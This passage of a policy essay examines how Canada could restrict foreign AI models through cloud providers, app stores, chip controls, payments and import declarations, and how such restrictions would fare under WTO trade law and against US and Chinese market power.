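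Canada can't stop downloads at its border. It could order a website to remove a model's weights, but anyone who already had a copy could share it. Gomes notes that the largest sharing site, Hugging Face, hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that free tools let people run compressed versions on home computers. After Kimi K3 appeared, the Trump administration reportedly revived the idea of banning Chinese models, but downloadable weights could make such a ban almost impossible to enforce (Uko, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*).

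A government can still forbid its own agencies and regulated businesses from using a model. In October 2026 the United States barred civilian agencies from using DeepSeek's products. To enforce a wider ban, Canada would need audits, whistleblowers or compulsory disclosure to find out what companies run on their own servers. The House Committee on Homeland Security found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. The administration has considered making companies disclose such use on their websites, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). This would affect companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent.

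Disclosure would work better for a large company with auditors than for a small one, but either may not know what its staff are doing. In a 2025 survey that Gomes cites, 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. In practice, an access condition for downloadable models would govern careful, visible users and miss the people most likely to misuse the models.

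The Brazilian accounting software falls between these cases. If it sends each request to the developer's servers, its network traffic may reveal which model it uses. If the software company has built in a renamed and retrained copy of the weights, a Canadian customs officer could not identify the model by inspecting the product, and would need the company's development records or a technical comparison of the two models. Canada could make the importer declare which models a product contains and penalise false declarations. Limiting this requirement to products in which the model does something risky would be sensible, because a rule covering every program with a chatbot would produce more declarations than anyone could check.

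The 2023 certification proposal includes the case of a car whose makers used an uncertified model only to design it. This would be even harder to check, because the finished car may contain no trace of the model, so only the manufacturer's records could prove the breach.

### Chips, clouds, app stores and payments

Canada could also act through companies that the developer or its customers depend on.

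| Point of control | Works best against | Main ways round it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Future training and large commercial services | Smuggling, renting chips abroad, using models that already exist |
| Cloud services | Models and computing power that customers rent | Using several providers, or running downloaded weights |
| App stores | New consumer users | Websites and copies that people have already installed |
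| Payment | Subscriptions and usage fees | Free models, foreign accounts and resellers |

Chips are the only physical goods in the table, and a few suppliers control them. According to Morrison Foerster, the American rule of November 2026 still applies to an advanced chip after it is built into a foreign product, however small a part it is. The rule also counts the combined computing power of linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting its chips between buildings.

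However, smugglers evade chip controls. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that people will get round any single point of control and recommends using several. Canada also couldn't impose chip controls alone, because it doesn't make advanced chips.

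A regulator can act quickly through app stores, but they reach only part of the market, as Italy found with DeepSeek. Payment companies could block payments to a developer without understanding its technology, as long as the regulator gave them a list of sellers. That would not stop free downloads, and it would have little effect on a developer with enough customers elsewhere.

Cloud providers are the best choice for this case. They know who their customers are, they can stop a service within hours, and the large ones have too much business in countries like Canada to ignore an order. Together with app stores, they could keep most ordinary users away from the hosted model. This would give Canada time and visibility, but it would not keep the model out of the country, because people could still use the downloadable copy.

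### A valuable market and few substitutes

The developer must also want to sell in Canada. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the leading American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which makes withdrawing from foreign markets unattractive. OpenAI changed its service to return to Italy, and DeepSeek changed its service to return to South Korea. Governments can respond to such pressure too. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its technological cooperation with China in exchange for American chips and a large data centre project.

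However, a developer that gives its weights away has no download revenue to lose. This problem may shrink, because the House Committee on Homeland Security describes open-weight models as a deliberate Chinese strategy that has now entered its "monetization phase". Once developers depend on paid services built around their free models, regulators can put pressure on them by threatening their access to foreign customers. Canada's market is also small, and many companies would leave it before they rebuilt a model or lobbied their own government to reform. Canada could address this more simply by acting with larger markets.

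Substitutes affect import bans and export bans differently. When Canada refuses a foreign model, the pressure on the developer depends on whether it can find other customers. The ban works better if Canadians have other models to use, because it then does them little harm. The pressure from a US refusal to export a model depends on whether foreign customers can find another supplier.

For exports, the evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether foreign buyers depend on American models. American models still led on hacking tests, so a bank that needed the best defensive tools had few alternatives. But many companies already preferred cheaper Chinese models for ordinary work, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump under Pressure from All Sides over Chinese AI Surge* (2026) reported in July. After the American order that took Fable 5 offline in June, CEPA, a think tank in Washington, wrote that European and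 Asian customers were looking for less erratic suppliers. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicted that some countries would turn to China.

An unpredictable restriction can also lead people to build substitutes. *Sovereign by necessity?* compares AI with satellite navigation. The United States could deny others its GPS signal in a crisis, and that possibility was enough for Europe, an ally, to build its own system. Oil traders similarly responded to sanctions by assembling a separate tanker fleet. Customers have less reason to pay for an alternative if the standard is published and it is clear how to regain access.

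A government should act on an imported product before its own companies depend on it. According to the congressional report, a House committee warned in 2012 about telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and taxpayers later spent billions of dollars to remove it. The report also finds that no American open-weight model can compete on price and performance. A ban today would therefore hurt American users, which helps explain why officials have considered disclosure instead.

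### What trade law allows

Canada clearly has the power to regulate its own market, but it has made promises to other members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), most importantly in three agreements.

- The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods. It requires members to treat one another's goods equally, and it generally prohibits import limits through quotas or licences, as *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) explains. It restricts export bans too.
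- The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) covers rules on the characteristics of goods and related production methods. Governments may set such rules for safety and other legitimate aims, but the rules may not restrict trade more than necessary.
- The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) also requires equal treatment of other members. A government owes foreign suppliers access to its market only in the kinds of service that it has listed.

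Lawyers haven't settled which agreement covers an AI model. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade* argues that generative AI is generally a service. That fits the Singapore cloud provider, but the car is plainly a good, and the Brazilian software could be either. Under any of the three agreements, Canada would need an exception to defend a rule that admits a program from one country and refuses an equally safe one from another.

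The GATT and the GATS both allow measures that are necessary to protect life or health, as long as governments don't use them to discriminate arbitrarily or to disguise protectionism. Both also have exceptions for essential security interests. In the appendix to their 2023 proposal, Trager and colleagues argue that AI trade restrictions would probably fit these exceptions, and that an international organisation's standard would support the restrictions under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. They apply the WTO's necessity test, which depends on how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available.

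They are right about the first question. Few aims are more important than public safety, and a government doesn't need to wait for scientists to agree. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that the WTO's Appellate Body, in a dispute over asbestos, accepted that a country may rely in good faith on a respected minority scientific opinion. Anupam Chander's *Artificial Intelligence and Trade* also finds that WTO rules leave room for governments to insist on responsible AI.

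The restrictions are harder to defend on the other questions. Banning the hosted version contributes less to safety if Canadians can still download the weights. Canada could also test the model itself, which would be a milder measure. Trager and colleagues expect agreement on international standards to make the restrictions easier to justify, but the government most likely to complain is one that never agreed to those standards. The EU's bans on certain uses of AI face similar doubts, although they don't depend on the seller's country. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024) concludes that the bans could conflict with both agreements.

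A dispute about shrimp is a closer precedent than any of these, and the appendix doesn't discuss it. The United States banned shrimp from countries that it hadn't certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted that a government could in principle restrict imports because of how they were produced. But it found that the United States had applied its ban unfairly, partly because the ban shut out shrimp from uncertified countries even when they were caught with turtle-safe nets. In 2001 it accepted a revised version that admitted such shipments and recognised foreign programmes of comparable effectiveness.

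A ban on all AI from uncertified countries would repeat the American mistake. Canada could avoid this by admitting any model whose developer proved that it met the standard, much as the EU exempts safe airlines from country-wide bans. The shrimp ruling also gives some support to a rule about the car, since that rule would concern how the car was designed. But lawyers disagree about whether the TBT agreement covers production methods that leave no trace in the product, so that rule would be riskier for Canada.

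The appendix also relies too readily on the security exceptions. It quotes the GATT's protection for any action that a state considers necessary for its essential security, but that protection applies only in situations concerning nuclear materials, arms and military supplies, or war or another emergency in international relations. WTO panels have claimed the right to check whether such a situation exists, and in 2022 they rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium. The protection might cover chips for a foreign army but would hardly cover accounting software.

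An access condition would have more legal support if the certifying organisation were open to every WTO member than if it were a club of friendly governments. The TBT agreement favours rules based on international standards, and the Appellate Body has held that standards don't count as international if they come from a body that countries can join only by invitation.

None of this would stop a determined government. The United States has blocked the appointment of WTO appeal judges for six years, now for the 100th time, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. As a result, a government that loses a case can often appeal to a court that can't hear it. The law is still a useful guide to what other countries will accept as fair. Governments can also discuss draft AI rules in the WTO's committee on technical barriers to trade before the rules take effect.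 *From transparency to standards* (Azevedo, 2025) considers this process increasingly relevant to AI. Canada would do well to present its rule there first.

### Why airlines raise fewer trade disputes

When the FAA downgraded Mexico, the Mexican government couldn't bring this kind of discrimination claim, because an annex to the GATS excludes air traffic rights and services directly related to using them. In air transport, the GATS covers only aircraft repair and maintenance, the selling and marketing of air transport, and computer reservation systems. The United States can therefore treat Mexican and Canadian airlines differently without needing a WTO exception. It does so under the safety clauses in its bilateral air service agreements.

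AI has no such annex, and other governments are unlikely to agree to one now. But countries could write a similar safety clause into their digital trade agreements. Each side would accept in advance that the other may suspend an AI service if the service's home regulator fails to correct a serious fault. The clause wouldn't bind a country that refused to sign, but it would give the signatories a firmer basis for suspending a service than an exception they would have to argue for afterwards.

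### When the targets are the United States and China

Airline bans have mostly fallen on countries that had far more to lose than the places imposing them. AI is different because the countries with the most dangerous models are also the main suppliers. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI and produced all 50 of the top-ranked models.

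If Canada refused to certify either country, its companies would lose nearly all the leading models at once. They would be less productive than foreign competitors and less able to defend themselves against attackers, who would keep using the banned models. American and Chinese developers would lose a small share of their sales. Most of the harm would fall on Canada, and the American and Chinese governments would know that it couldn't keep the ban up for long.

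They could also retaliate. The American ban on DeepSeek covered only civilian agencies, but China's commerce ministry still promised "all necessary measures" against actions that cause substantive harm to its interests (Zhang, 2026, *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*). Even the United States has been cautious. In 2025 its Commerce Department considered listing several Chinese AI laboratories, which would effectively have cut Americans off from their technology (*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI*, 2026). By October 2026 it had not listed the companies behind the open-weight models (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). If the United States hesitates to ban Chinese models, a smaller economy is unlikely to ban both Chinese and American ones.

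A large group that included the EU would have more influence, especially over companies. It could block sales of new American and Chinese models until they passed its tests, and a developer could comply without waiting for its government. But the group would learn little about secret or military projects, and it couldn't stop the US government from cutting off access again. To address those problems, it would need the consent of the American and Chinese governments.

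If joining the group meant giving up downloadable models from uncertified countries, poorer members would lose the most, although they had done the least to create the risk. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips that AI needs. Elsewhere, a free model that runs on ordinary servers may be the only practical alternative to depending on a foreign service. Richer members should pay for access to tested models on monitored cloud services, because a country with no affordable alternative has a strong reason to ignore the ban.
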